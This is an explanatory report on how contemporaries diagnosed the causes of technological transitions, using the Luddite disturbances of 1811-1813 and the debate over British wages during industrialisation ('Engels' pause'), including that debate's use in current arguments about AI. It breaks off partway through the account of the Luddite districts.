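# How Well People Judge the Causes of a Technological Transition While They Live Through It

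## What a correct diagnosis would consist of

A technological transition is a period of years in which new machines or methods change how a large part of a society works and earns its living. The standard example is the spread of textile machinery in Britain from the late eighteenth century, and a later one is the spread of computers. People living through a transition petition, strike, invest, change trades and pass laws based on what they think is happening and why, long before historians and economists form a view of it. Scholars have since re-examined several transitions with better data, so we can assess how good those judgements were. A fair assessment takes care, because people who seem to disagree are often answering different questions.

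The English hosiery trade in 1812 is a good example of this. Since March 1811 bands of men around Nottingham had been smashing stocking frames, the hand-worked knitting machines on which the district's framework knitters made stockings and lace. People called the men Luddites after Ned Ludd, the imaginary leader whose name appeared on letters threatening employers. Between February and May 1812 a knitter, a manufacturer, a magistrate and a minister each told the government or Parliament what had gone wrong.

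Thomas Large, a knitter with seventeen years in the trade who earned between ten and a half and fifteen shillings a week, testified to a committee of the House of Commons on 13 May 1812. Luddite Bicentenary's *13th May 1812* (2012) summarises his evidence. He said that 1,200 frames had been at work in 1807 and that only 150 remained. He blamed this on some manufacturers passing off a cheap lace, looped once instead of twice, as the best quality, though it lost its shape in the wash. He thought the wartime trade blockades had led to this practice. He wanted Parliament to ban the lace and regulate the rents that knitters paid for their frames.

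Thomas Hayne, a lace manufacturer, had already written to the Home Office on 12 February. Luddite Bicentenary's *12th February 1812* (2012) reproduces his letter in full. He wrote that the disturbances arose "more from want of work than the prices given for their labour", and that the men objected to the sort of work some masters made on the machines, not to any particular machine. Trade had been flat for about two years. Small makers responded by cutting pay or quality, or by paying workers in goods, and the larger houses had to follow or lose sales.

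Robert Baker, a magistrate, gave a similar account in a letter from Nottingham dated 6 February, which is included in the National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?*, but added that corn was scarce. He reported that in many places a fifth of the frame workers had been idle before the trouble began. Some hosiers, the merchants who gave out the work, took advantage of this to offer less, and then undersold in London the hosiers who paid the full price. The men mainly attacked the frames of the hosiers who underpaid, he wrote, but also newer, wider frames that sped up the work.

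Richard Ryder, the Home Secretary, traced the causes further back in his speech of 14 February, which is in Hansard, the printed record of parliamentary debates. He said that South America had opened to British trade four years earlier, and that outsiders bought frames to rent out in the boom that followed. About two years later the market began to fail and the manufacturers dismissed workers. Ryder proposed making frame-breaking a capital crime because he thought the existing penalty, fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony, had failed.

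None of the four named a new machine as the main cause, though machines were what the men broke.

### Five judgements

These accounts are easier to compare when each diagnosis is split into five judgements: the fact, the cause, the mechanism, the duration and the remedy.

A correct diagnosis has to establish whether something is changing, and what. In late 1811 people disagreed even about this. In November the Duke of Newcastle reported to the Home Secretary that a newly invented machine let manufacturers employ women in place of men. Three weeks later the *Nottingham Review* told its readers that the frames were not of a new construction, and that men were breaking them because they produced worthless goods. *'Engines of Mischief'* (Randall 2006) quotes both. Hayne's letter suggests that two informed observers could disagree because old machines had been put to a new use. The wide frames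 dated from an earlier fashion for pantaloons, and when the Continent stopped buying pantaloons, the frames' owners used them to make stockings two at a time.

The cause of a change is something without which the change would not have happened, or would have been much smaller. The framework knitters' own committee resolved in February 1812 that the war with France was "the principal Cause" of their distress, in an address that Luddite Bicentenary's *17th February 1812* (2012) gives in full. Hansard records that four days after Ryder's speech, one MP blamed Napoleon's measures, another the continuance of the war, and a third the mistaken policy of the British ministers. All three were talking about the collapse of trade, and they disagreed mostly about whom to hold responsible, which can look very like a disagreement about cause.

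The mechanism is the chain of steps from cause to effect. Large and Ryder both started from lost overseas trade. In Large's account, the loss pushed manufacturers into selling bad lace, which then ruined the trade. In Ryder's, it left too many knitters and frames for the orders that remained. A ban on bad lace would make sense if Large was right but would do nothing if Ryder was.

Duration is how long the change will last. Hayne expected the masters to pay more for stockings "whenever the trade requires a greater supply", which suggests he saw a temporary slump. The knitters' committee thought the cheap net threatened the survival of British cotton lace-making. A knitter deciding whether to apprentice his son to the trade needed to know which view was right.

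The remedy, meaning what would help, does not follow automatically from the other four parts of a diagnosis. J. T. Becher, another magistrate, mainly blamed oppressive hosiers, according to University of Nottingham's *Luddism*, and he wanted an Act to regulate frame rents. Large had asked for the same thing, among other requests, though he blamed fraud and blockades. Spencer Perceval, the Prime Minister and Chancellor of the Exchequer, accepted that the riots probably came from a decay of trade, but he argued from this against an inquiry, since no committee could reopen the Continent to British goods. Whatever the cause, he asked, "would any body deny the necessity of putting them down?" The House refused the inquiry by 40 votes to 15. His argument is hard to fault on public order but much weaker on the distress, because the choice of remedy there depends heavily on what went wrong.

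A person can be right on one of these judgements and wrong on the next, as an invented case shows. A town has 1,000 joiners, and 300 of them lose their jobs within two years. Over the same period, the workshops install cutting machines. Interest rates also rise, so fewer families buy houses and fewer order furniture. A joiner called Ada tells a town meeting that layoffs are spreading, that the machines caused them by doing the joiners' bench work, that the jobs are gone for good, and that the town should pay relief to anyone out of work.

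Ten years later a historian looks at a similar town nearby, which faced the same interest rates but whose workshops bought no machines. It lost 240 joiners' jobs in every 1,000. On this comparison the machines account for 300 − 240 = 60 of the losses in Ada's town. Those 60 joiners worked in shops without machines, which closed when the shops with machines undersold them, so no machine replaced them at their own bench. Most of the other 240 were back at work within three years. Ada therefore had the fact right but the main cause and the mechanism wrong, and for most of the joiners the duration too. Her remedy was still sound, because relief helps people who are out of work whatever the cause. Her mistake about the cause would have mattered a great deal if she had asked for a ban on cutting machines.

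This story illustrates four terms. Ada's speech is a *contemporary diagnosis*, a claim made during the transition about what is happening, why, how long it will last or what would help. The *later consensus* is the view that most specialists hold in reviews and surveys after the event, so one historian with one comparison is not a consensus. The rise in interest rates is a *confounder*, something else that changes at the same time and could produce the same effect. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the suspected cause, here the same town in the same years with no cutting machines.

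Nobody can observe what would have happened without the machines, so the historian used the second town as a stand-in. If cheap furniture from Ada's town took customers from the town next door, the machines also caused some of the 240 losses there, and the estimate of 60 is too low. Comparing two towns also can't settle whether the country as a whole lost joiners' jobs, because families who saved money on furniture may have spent it on other things that joiners make.

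### Four measures

People who argue about machines and workers use four measures, and they often cite one to support a claim that needs another.

A *real wage* is a money wage adjusted for prices. If a worker's weekly pay rises from 10 to 12 shillings while a week's food and rent rise from 5 to 8 shillings, the pay used to cover 10 ÷ 5 = 2 weeks of food and rent and now covers 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5, a fall of a quarter. This is the *real consumption wage*, which divides pay by the prices of what workers buy and measures living standards. The *real product wage* divides the same pay by the prices of what the economy produces. If those prices had not changed, the worker's product wage would have risen by a fifth while the consumption wage fell by a quarter. The gap can be wide in a country that mainly produces cloth but whose workers spend much of their pay on bread.

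*Labour productivity* is output per worker or per hour worked. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics explainer *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* compares two firms that dig trenches. Alice's ten workers dig a mile a day by hand, and Bob's two workers dig a mile a day with an excavator. Alice's firm digs 0.1 miles per worker a day and Bob's digs 0.5, five times as much.

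Suppose Bob's excavator costs as much as eight more workers. Bob then uses the equivalent of ten workers to dig a mile, just as Alice does. *Total factor productivity*, or TFP, compares output with all the measured inputs together, so both firms have a TFP of 1 ÷ 10 = 0.1. Carlos's firm also has two workers and the same kind of excavator but digs a mile and a half, so its TFP is 1.5 ÷ 10 = 0.15. Something other than labour and machinery explains the extra half mile.

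For a whole economy, statisticians usually work with growth rates. The method is *growth accounting*, and it goes back to the economist Robert Solow:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × growth of capital) − (labour's share of income × growth of labour)

If output grows by 3 per cent, capital by 4 and labour by 1, and capital receives 30 per cent of income, then TFP growth is 3 − (0.3 × 4) − (0.7 × 1) = 1.1 per cent. TFP growth is what remains of output growth after subtracting the contributions of the inputs statisticians can measure. Solow described this remainder as technical change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook of concepts, *Office of Productivity and Technology*, notes that it can also include better management and economies of scale. The weights rest on the assumption that competition makes firms pay for each input exactly what it adds to output. As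 Bob's excavator shows, a new machine can greatly raise labour productivity without changing TFP.

The *labour share* is the part of national income that goes to workers, including what the self-employed earn by their own labour. It equals pay per worker divided by output per worker, both valued at the prices of what the economy produces, so the product wage is the right measure of pay here. If output per worker rises from 20 to 30 while pay rises from 12 to 15, workers earn a quarter more but their share falls from 60 to 50 per cent, so someone who reports that workers gained and someone who reports that they lost ground may both be reading the figures correctly.

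### The cases and the rule

Four historical cases supply most of the evidence.

The longest-running dispute is over whether British workers' real wages kept up with output per worker during industrialisation, roughly from 1780 to the 1840s, and, if not, whether machines were the reason. Allen (2009) recounts in *Engels’ pause* that Ricardo and Malthus expected population growth to hold wages down, Marx expected labour-saving machinery to do it, and Friedrich Engels described the condition of the workers in a book of 1845. Economic historians still argue over the figures, with Robert Allen and Gregory Clark on opposite sides.

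The Luddite disturbances began in the Midlands in March 1811 and soon spread to the cotton district around Manchester and the woollen district of Yorkshire. *Writings of the Luddites* (Binfield, 2004) dates the most intense years to 1811 to 1813. Workers, employers, magistrates and ministers disputed how much of the distress came from machines and how much from war, lost trade and the price of food.

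The computer productivity paradox takes its name from a remark Solow made in 1987: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists spent the following years arguing over whether computers were doing little for output, whether the statistics failed to capture their effects, or whether the gains were still to come. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) assesses the rival explanations one by one.

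The China shock is economists' name for the rapid growth of Chinese exports around the start of this century and its effects on the countries that bought them, above all the United States. American factory employment fell steeply in the same period, while factories were also automating. This report includes a case about trade because economists and politicians disputed whether trade or technology had destroyed the jobs. Anyone who blamed imports for job losses caused by robots, or the reverse, made the same kind of error about cause as Ada.

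A fifth case is American unemployment around 1960, which some Americans blamed on automation and others on weak demand, meaning too little spending in the economy as a whole. It serves as a check on the four main cases because fewer people remember it, and the main cases may be famous partly because contemporaries misjudged them.

To judge all five, this report compares each contemporary diagnosis with the later consensus, one judgement at a time, and marks a judgement unsettled where no consensus exists. A consensus can be partial or overturned, so a match with it is strong evidence that someone was right, but not proof. The comparison must also test the claim the person actually made. Thomas Large spoke about his own trade in his own district, so findings about national wages would not show whether he was right.

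## Did British wages stagnate after 1780, and did machines cause it?

The dispute over British living standards began while the new machinery was still spreading. Its most famous text is *The Condition of the Working Class in England*, published in 1845 by Friedrich Engels, the heir to a German manufacturing family. The contents list of a 1980 English edition, *Condition of the working class in England*, shows that Engels covered the trades one at a time, including stocking weavers, potters and dressmakers, and gave a section to revolts against machinery. He accused the industrialists of growing "rich on the misery of the mass of wage earners", a line Allen quotes at the head of his article. The charge makes two claims, that workers stayed poor and that employers kept the gains from rising output. Much of the later argument comes from confusing the two.

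Ricardo, Malthus and Marx also expected wages to stay flat. Ricardo and Malthus blamed population growth, though Ricardo later came to fear machinery as well, and Marx blamed labour-saving machines. Because they all made the same prediction, a wage index could have confirmed it without showing who was right about the cause.

Others thought that workers were doing well. In an 1830 review of a book by the poet Robert Southey, the historian and politician Thomas Babington Macaulay answered that British labourers enjoyed more physical comfort than the people of any equally large part of the old world (reprinted in Liberty Fund's *Lord Macaulay writes a devastating review of Southey's Colloquies*). He was probably right, since Allen found that real wages in eighteenth-century Britain and the Low Countries were the highest in Eurasia. But Macaulay was comparing countries, so his claim doesn't show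 whether a labourer in 1830 lived better than his grandfather had. The economist Nassau Senior gave a reason to expect improvement, arguing in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* that the main way to enlarge the fund that maintained labourers was to make their labour more productive.

John Stuart Mill claimed that workers' condition had improved. The Victorian Web's *"Chartism" and the Rhetoric of Partisanship* describes how he used this claim to defend the Poor Law of 1834 against the essayist Thomas Carlyle, who called such talk "a bitter mockery". Carlyle made a better point in *Chartism* (1840) when he argued that statistics had not yet shown whether the working man's condition was getting better or worse. He complained that nobody had correctly worked out the average day's wage for any part of the country, even over a single decade, so that "the present itself is unknown to us".

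He was right about this. The nearest thing to national figures was a few writers' estimates of the country's income around 1800, after the government brought in an income tax. Allen reports that Beeke's figures imply a total of £204 million and Bell's £243 million, and that Patrick Colquhoun's come to £241 million once scaled up to include Scotland. All three are within about 12 per cent of the standard modern estimate of £232 million. But a total for one year cannot show growth, and nobody had a comparable total for 1780 or a price index to compare the value of money between years. Even in 2009 Allen had estimates of real output for only five years between 1760 and 1860, and he filled the gaps by interpolation.

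### The wage series

Economic historians compiled the missing figures slowly. George Wood published cotton workers' wages in 1910, and scholars still use his figures, but they cover one industry and are not adjusted for prices. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published estimates of national output in which output per worker grew by 1.3 per cent a year between 1800 and 1830. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2020) puts the rate at 0.31 per cent, using annual output figures that Stephen Broadberry and colleagues published in 2015. Over thirty years, output per worker would grow by 47 per cent at the first rate and about 10 per cent at the second. Anyone who compared flat wages with the 1962 estimate therefore had a much larger gap to explain than probably existed.

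Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson concluded in the *Economic History Review* in 1983 that workers' material gains after 1820 were bigger than earlier optimists had claimed, even after counting health and the environment. Atkinson (2025) quotes the passage in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*. Gains after 1820 are compatible with flat wages before then.

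Charles Feinstein took the opposite side in 1998 in "Pessimism Perpetuated". He divided the average money earnings of manual workers by a cost-of-living index and found that real earnings rose by only 12 per cent between 1780 and 1840. Crafts gives the rise over the same period for three later series, including Robert Allen's and Gregory Clark's. Allen kept Feinstein's money earnings but rebuilt the cost-of-living index from what he considered the best parts of Feinstein's and Clark's, which raised the figure to 18 per cent. Clark's series rises by 46.5 per cent. Allen attributed this larger rise mainly to Clark's price index, but Clark's money wages differ too.

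Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal Wages?*, used payments to workers hired by the year, and their series rises by 35 per cent. Most earlier estimates of annual income start from day wages, but nobody knows how many days a year a day-labourer worked. If a man earned 20 pence a day for 250 days a year and his son earned the same for 300, the son's yearly income was a fifth higher, but an index of day wages would show no change. Humphries and Weisdorf found that day wages understate incomes during the industrial revolution. One weakness of their method is that workers on yearly contracts may have fared better than people who had to look for work each week. It is also arguable whether people were better off if their income rose because they worked more days.

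The four estimates range from 12 to 46.5 per cent, or about 0.2 to 0.6 per cent a year. A worker comparing one year with the next could not have distinguished either rate from zero, especially when food prices could rise sharply in a single season.

Clark and Allen also disagreed about output. Clark argued that manual workers' real incomes rose much more than output per head did. This result depended on slow growth in output as well as fast growth in wages. He put the rise in output per head between 1760 and 1860 at 29 per cent, where Nicholas Crafts had put it at 73. Much of the difference comes from their estimates of British income in 1801. Clark thought that tax evasion had hidden a good deal of property income that year, because the rents he found in the Charity Commission's records were higher than the tax returns implied. Allen replied that those were rents on new lettings, which rise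 faster than average rents during an inflation. He also pointed out that Beeke, Bell and Colquhoun, writing at the time, had arrived at totals near the lower figure for 1801. Their totals could not be used to measure growth in their own day, but they helped to test Clark's estimate of it two centuries later. Allen added that even Clark's wage index shows a pause, though with a smaller shift of income away from labour.

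None of the series measures hours, danger, child labour or the loss of independence. The columnist Sarah O'Connor, in *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?*, quotes the historian E. P. Thompson's remark that some of the bitterest conflicts of the time were about such things. Engels wrote about many of these matters, so a wage index tests only part of what he claimed.

### A shortage of capital

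Allen's explanation is the most influential. He compared Feinstein's 12 per cent rise in real wages with an estimated 46 per cent rise in output per worker between 1780 and 1840, and he called this period of nearly constant wages "Engels' pause". Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent. Allen wanted one mechanism that would explain both periods.

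He began with a production function, a formula for the output that an economy gets from its inputs:

Y = f(A × L, K, T)

Y is national output, L the number of workers, K the stock of capital (buildings, machines, roads, houses) and T the land. A is an index of technical progress that multiplies L, so an invention has the same effect on output as a larger workforce. The usual version of this formula holds each input's share of income constant, so it can't be used to study changes in those shares. Allen therefore chose a more flexible form and fitted it to the shares in 1770 and 1860. Between those years, labour's share fell from 68 to 58 per cent and rents from 22 to 10 per cent, while profits rose from 10 to 32 per cent. Labour's share is higher in these values than in his historical series, where it falls from about 60 per cent to about half, but the size of the fall is similar.

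The fit gave Allen an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of about 0.2, which means that if labour becomes 10 per cent more expensive relative to capital, employers raise capital per worker by only about 2 per cent. He gave two reasons for this low value. A large part of investment went into housing and town infrastructure, which every new industrial job required in roughly fixed amounts. Many trades also had only one practical way to do the work. In the 1760s, for example, weavers in England and India used similar looms, although English wages were much higher.

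A low elasticity makes capital scarce when technology improves. If a mill has 100 workers and 100 looms, and an improvement lets one worker mind two looms, the mill can't weave more cloth until it has more looms. It needs only 50 workers, and with 100 people wanting those jobs, workers have little power to bargain for higher wages, so the owner's profit rises. If the owner spends the profit on another 100 looms, the mill needs all 100 workers again, and each produces twice as much as before. Mills that compete for workers can then pay them more.

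The spending on looms depends on who saves. Household budgets from the period indicate that workers on average saved nothing, so Allen let all saving come from capitalists and landlords:

saving = 0.196 × profits + 0.138 × rents

As profits take a larger share of income, the country saves more even if nobody becomes thriftier. In Allen's data, profits rose from 25.9 to 38.5 per cent of national income between 1800 and 1840, while rents fell from 18.3 to 12.5 per cent. The formula gives saving of 7.6 per cent of income in 1800 and 9.3 per cent in 1840. Each year, saving adds to the capital stock and 2.4 per cent of the existing stock wears out.

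In the simulation, technical progress speeds up after 1800, from 0.4 to 1.3 per cent a year. Capital fails to keep up, the profit rate and the profit share rise, and wages stay flat. The high profits, which Engels denounced, then pay for more investment, until by the middle of the century capital is growing as fast as the technology requires and wages rise with output.

Allen fitted the model only to the shares in 1770 and 1860, and the simulated turning point still fell at the right date. This was a real test of the model, but passing it shows only that a shortage of capital could have produced the series he used. The model also has a single good, so the price of what workers buy is the same as the price of what they make. Crafts's criticism starts from the difference between those prices.

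Allen used the model to separate Marx's cause from Malthus's. When he held technical progress at its pre-industrial rate, there was no growth and no change in inequality. When he restored technical progress but removed population growth, the pause disappeared and wages rose almost in step with output per worker. Ordinary saving could supply the capital because there were no extra people to house and equip. But the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages rose strongly, so population growth alone cannot have caused the pause. Allen concluded that the pause needed both fast technical progress and fast population growth, at a time when capital had not caught up.

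In these runs, removing the inventions eliminates the gap between wages and output because output no longer grows, but it does not make the average worker richer.

### Which prices

Crafts accepted Feinstein's money wages, although he could have chosen more optimistic ones, but changed the data he used with them. He used the annual output estimates of Broadberry and colleagues, published six years after Allen's article. These come with a GDP deflator, an index of the prices of everything the economy produces, which let him calculate the real product wage as well as the real consumption wage.

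Labour's share follows from a short formula:

new share = old share × (wage ratio ÷ productivity ratio)

In Allen's data, labour received 55.3 per cent of income in 1780. His headline figures have real wages rising by 12 per cent and output per worker by 46 per cent between then and 1840. Together they imply that labour's share fell to 55.3 × 1.12 ÷ 1.46 = 42.4 per cent, a drop of nearly thirteen points. His own series for the share falls less, to 49.0 per cent. His calculations used his own wage index, which rose by 18 per cent, not 12, and Crafts found that Allen's method should have given 39 per cent for output per worker, not 46.

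Crafts's own headline figures are rises of 65.3 per cent in product wages and 54.3 per cent in output per worker up to 1850. His text dates both rises from 1780, but they come from a table in which 1770 equals 100, so they cover eighty years. He put labour's share in 1770 at 61.0 per cent, which implies a share of 61.0 × 1.653 ÷ 1.543 = 65.3 per cent in 1850. Measured from 1780, product wages rose by about 70 per cent and output per worker by about 48 per cent, which gives almost the same share in 1850.

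These two calculations cover different periods, and labour's share in Crafts's table was higher in 1850 than in 1840 (59.2 per cent) or 1860 (60.2 per cent). A fairer comparison uses 1780 to 1840 for both and starts labour's share at 56 per cent, roughly midway between the two men's figures for 1780.

| Figures used, 1780–1840 | Rise in real wage (%) | Rise in output per worker (%) | Wage ratio ÷ productivity ratio | Labour's share in 1840 (%) |
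|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline figures in Allen | 12 | 46 | 0.767 | 43.0 |
| Allen's cost-of-living index, corrected output | 18 | 39 | 0.849 | 47.5 |
| Crafts, consumption wage | 20.8 | 38.4 | 0.873 | 48.9 |
| Crafts, product wage | 44.1 | 38.4 | 1.042 | 58.3 |

Better figures for wages and output shift the estimated change in labour's share by about six points. Switching from consumer prices to output prices, with the same money wages and output, then shifts it by more than nine points and turns a fall into a small rise.

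Crafts uses the right wage index for labour's share, the product wage. He agrees that the consumption wage lagged behind output per worker, rising by 27 per cent between 1770 and 1840 while output per worker rose by 44 per cent. His figures show labour's share falling from 61.0 per cent in 1770 to 55.8 per cent in 1800, then recovering. He argues that any pause in labour's share came in the late eighteenth century, before steam power mattered, and was shorter and shallower than economists had supposed. Between 1770 and 1860, profits rose from 17.2 to 31.3 per cent of income, but the landlords' share fell from 21.8 to 8.5 per cent and workers' share hardly changed.

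Allen had foreseen an objection about prices, so he also calculated the shares in each year's money, which needs no price index. Labour's share still fell, from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841. This result is harder for Crafts to dismiss, and it moves the disagreement to the money value of national output, for which Allen adapted Deane and Cole's estimates and Crafts relied on newer ones. Allen's later study of social tables, in which writers of the period listed the country's classes with their numbers and incomes, supports Crafts. Crafts reports that it put labour's share at 56.6 per cent in both 1798 and 1846, so the large fall that Allen described in 2009 looks doubtful.

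### War, harvests, tariffs and population

If employers as a whole did not take a larger share from workers, something else has to explain why wages bought so little more. Allen listed the main candidates. Bad harvests and the wars against Napoleon raised food prices at the start of the nineteenth century, and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, kept them high until 1846. After 1870 cheap American grain lowered them again. Allen called these factors incidental because his model reproduced both phases without them. This isn't a strong reason, because a model fitted to the shares of 1770 and 1860 will attribute to capital whatever produced those shares. That includes expensive bread, if the shares depend on a wage index in which bread prices weigh heavily.

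Crafts's two wage series show how much of the slow wage growth prices could explain. Between 1780 and 1840 the product wage rose by 44 per cent and the consumption wage by 21 per cent, so the cost of living rose by about 19 per cent relative to the price of what Britain produced. Most of that gap opened between 1800 and 1830, a period of war and then of the Corn Laws. The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) concludes from the same comparison that the "villains of the Industrial Revolution were politicians, not machines."

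That conclusion is too simple, because machines probably caused part of the gap. Mechanised mills made cotton cloth much cheaper, and Britain exported a great deal of it. Crafts cites an index of the terms of trade, the price of exports relative to imports, which fell from 196 in 1801 to 109 in 1840, so a given quantity of British exports bought 44 per cent less from abroad. Falling export prices lower the GDP deflator, which raises the product wage, but they don't let a weaver buy more food. Some of the benefit of cheap cloth went to foreign customers. None of the sources discussed here measures how much of the gap came from food prices and how much from cheap cloth.

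Population growth is the best-supported rival cause, since both sides give it a large part. Crafts estimates that the population grew by 0.36 per cent a year between 1700 and 1770 and by 1.13 per cent between 1770 and 1820. Before industrialisation, it could grow by a little under 0.5 per cent a year without lowering wages. By 1820 the population was therefore about 35 per cent larger than it would have been at that rate. In earlier times each extra 10 per cent of people had lowered real wages by about 7 per cent, so the extra 35 per cent would have lowered them by about a quarter, but the consumption wage rose by 11.6 per cent. The review *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021) concludes that slow wage growth may count as a good outcome in these circumstances. The estimated fall in wages assumes that, without the new technology, the old relation between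 population and wages would still have held after 1770, which nobody can check directly.

There may have been too few machines to have the effects that either side attributed to them. Textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13.4 per cent of British workers even in 1851. Crafts calculates that steam added no more than 0.02 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth before 1830. In that year, all the steam engines in Britain supplied about 165,000 horsepower. He estimates that total factor productivity grew by 0.38 per cent a year between 1800 and 1830, a little over half of Allen's figure. When output grows this slowly, wages cannot grow fast however employers and workers divide it. This weakens both Engels's account and the idea that workers missed out on a technological boom. But Crafts accepts that mechanisation was devastating for particular trades, above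 all the handloom weavers.

### The episode in the argument over AI

Carl Benedikt Frey's book *The Technology Trap* (2019) brought Allen's figures of 12 and 46 per cent to a wider public as a warning about artificial intelligence, and writers on AI have repeated the story since. Fortune (2026) said that British pay stagnated for more than fifty years while productivity soared. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) describes the same two phases. In China, the Sanlihe studio held a seminar on 22 October 2026 on avoiding an "Engels' pause" in the age of AI, according to Eastmoney's *AI时代别让“恩格斯停顿”重演* (2026).

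People who cite the episode as a warning often add a cause that Allen did not propose. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxes on the tokens AI models process, cites Allen when it states that wages stagnated because workers lacked bargaining power. Allen's model does not include bargaining; the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, and it stays low because capital is scarce. The bargaining argument is Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson's. MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026) summarises their view that new technology raises wages only when it creates new tasks or new demand for labour and workers have enough power to claim a share. Their view may be correct, but Allen's figures are not evidence for it. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) accept that historians dispute the course of real wages across the economy, and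 they call only the collapse of weavers' wages "incontrovertible".

The other side relies on research by Crafts. The Economist uses the GDP deflator to argue that the wage pause is a poor guide to AI. Atkinson, using the same research, blames the pause on war debt and poor harvests and calls the usual story "at best contested". Both are right that labour's share of income probably did not collapse. But readers may take more reassurance from this than the evidence supports, because by the consumption wage, the first half-century of industrialisation brought most families very little.

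Even if Allen is right, the pattern may not repeat. In an opinion article for Caixin, *恩格斯停顿会重演吗？* (2026), Li Jia and Zhang Dandan point out that the second phase of his model depends on machines that need workers. In that phase capital catches up, and each new machine then raises the value of a worker. If AI can do the work instead, extra capital may go on raising the owners' share. But labour's share can fall without pay falling. In *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), Autor and Kausik prove that wages in a competitive economy are highest at a particular labour share, and that when the share is above that level, further automation raises wages while lowering the share. They estimate that the share is above that level in all twelve industrial countries they studied, and that its decline accounted for 16 per cent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. The proof assumes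 competition, which Acemoglu and Johnson doubt.

### Which judgements are settled

The only settled point is that the slow wage growth did not last. Ricardo, Malthus and Marx were all wrong to expect wages to stay flat. By Crafts's figures, real consumption wages grew by about 1 per cent a year between 1830 and 1860, slightly faster than output per worker. By Allen's, they grew by 1.61 per cent a year from 1860 to 1900. Engels published his book at about the time the slow phase was ending, but he could not have known that from the figures then available.

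Specialists broadly accept that output per worker rose by a little under 40 per cent between 1780 and 1840, but they disagree about whether the consumption wage rose a third as much or more than output per worker did. Most use Feinstein's and Allen's series, which are at the low end, so Engels's claim that workers gained little has respectable support. His claim that capitalists took the gains has lost support since 2009, because the rise in profits seems to have come largely at the landlords' expense.

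The cause and the mechanism remain open. Allen and Crafts agree that population growth held wages down, and in both accounts the average worker would have earned no more without the machines. They disagree about whether the machines widened the gap between wages and output through a shortage of capital, or whether output grew slowly and high food prices took much of what workers gained.

The right remedy is also unsettled, because it depends on the cause. If capital was short, a law that forced wages up in 1820 would have cut the profits that paid for new investment, and Allen writes that wages rising in line with productivity were "not a viable option". If the problem was the price of bread, Parliament could have helped at once by letting in foreign grain.

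## The Luddite disturbances of 1811-1813: machines, war and bread prices

National wage figures cannot show what one trade went through in one bad year, and the men who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 faced several troubles at once. From 1807 the British government issued the Orders in Council, decrees blockading the European ports under Napoleon's control. The Orders offended the United States, which closed its ports to British ships in 1809. As Randall recounts, Lancashire cotton and Yorkshire wool lost the American market they had built up, a speculative boom collapsed, and the harvests of 1810 and 1811 fell short. By May 1812 a quarter of wheat (eight bushels) cost 126 shillings on average, double the price of the 1790s, according to Navickas in *Luddism, Incendiarism, and the Defence of Rural 'Task-scapes' in 1812*. Over the same period, employers in three textile districts were installing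 new machines or putting old ones to new uses. Anyone judging how far the machines were to blame therefore also had to account for the trade war, the slump and the bad harvests.

### Three districts, three machines

Knitters in the Midlands objected to cheap stockings made on the old, wide pantaloon frames. A skilled knitter made a stocking as a tube, but a worker with little training could use a wide frame to knit flat cloth, which others cut up and sewed into stockings called cut-ups. Hosiers could give this work to women and apprentices. The knitters believed that a charter from Charles II outlawed cut-ups and allowed the destruction of the frames that made them.

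Pay explains which frames the knitters attacked in 1811 at least as well as hostility to machines does. Early that year knitters at Arnold, near Nottingham, removed the jack-wires from the offending frames, stopping them without ruining them. They left the wires in local churches as hostages for fair prices, as Griffin recounts in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*. Frame-breaking followed in March, and on 26 March the hosiers agreed to recommend the old rates of pay. The attacks died down within weeks and did not return in force until the autumn, when trade worsened and more hosiers made cut-ups. On 10 November attackers at Bulwell destroyed a hosier's wide frames but spared his standard ones. By the end of the month, men were also smashing standard frames if the owners paid reduced rates or gave the work to women.

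In Yorkshire, the shearing frame directly replaced skilled men. Croppers finished woollen cloth by raising its surface and shearing it smooth by hand. The frame did the cutting mechanically and threatened to end their trade. The mill owner William Horsfall had installed shearing frames in 1807, but the croppers did not start breaking them until February 1812. The slump helps explain the delay. Cloth finished by hand cost more, which mattered less while orders were plentiful. When orders dried up, small master dressers lost work to the mills and reluctantly bought frames themselves. The slump was therefore one reason the machines spread, so it makes little sense to divide the distress between them as if they were independent causes.

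The croppers chose their targets carefully. At Honley they smashed a shearing frame that its owner, James Brook, had already taken apart, and left his hand shears alone. By early April they had cleared the frames from most of the small workshops, but the large mills had guards. On 12 April William Cartwright and a party of soldiers beat off an attack on his mill at Rawfolds, and two of the attackers died. About a fortnight later gunmen killed Horsfall on the road home from market.

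In Lancashire and Cheshire rioters attacked power looms, which had only just become profitable for weaving coarse calico. Handloom weavers feared that the looms would end weaving at home, as they eventually did, but the crowds had other grievances too. On 13 April 1812 spinners, colliers and carters seized food in Macclesfield, and the next day the same people attacked the steam-loom factories. About a week later defenders and troops killed several rioters around Burton's mill at Middleton. Only two of the dead worked in cotton; the others were two miners, a baker, a joiner and a glazier. The baker may have been there because of looms, wages, politics or the price of flour, and nobody can now say which. On 24 April rioters burned down a mill at Westhoughton that held some 170 steam looms.

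### What contemporaries blamed

The grievances in the workers' letters differ by district. One letter to George Rowbottom, a hosier near Nottingham, threatened him with hanging unless he gave out only work that was "full fashion full price". It contained no complaint about a new machine. Ned Ludd's "Clerk", writing to a Mr Smith near Holmfirth in Yorkshire, ordered him to pull down "those detestable Shearing Frames", but also attributed "all the Miseries of our Country" to Spencer Perceval's government. These letters are good evidence of people's grievances, but they don't always show who held them. A Gloucestershire letter signed "E. Lud", which demanded better pay and cheaper grain, turned out to have been written by a fifteen-year-old boy.

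The knitters also made their case formally, collecting over 10,000 signatures in a few days in April 1812 for a law against frauds in their trade. The bill reached the House of Lords, which rejected it.
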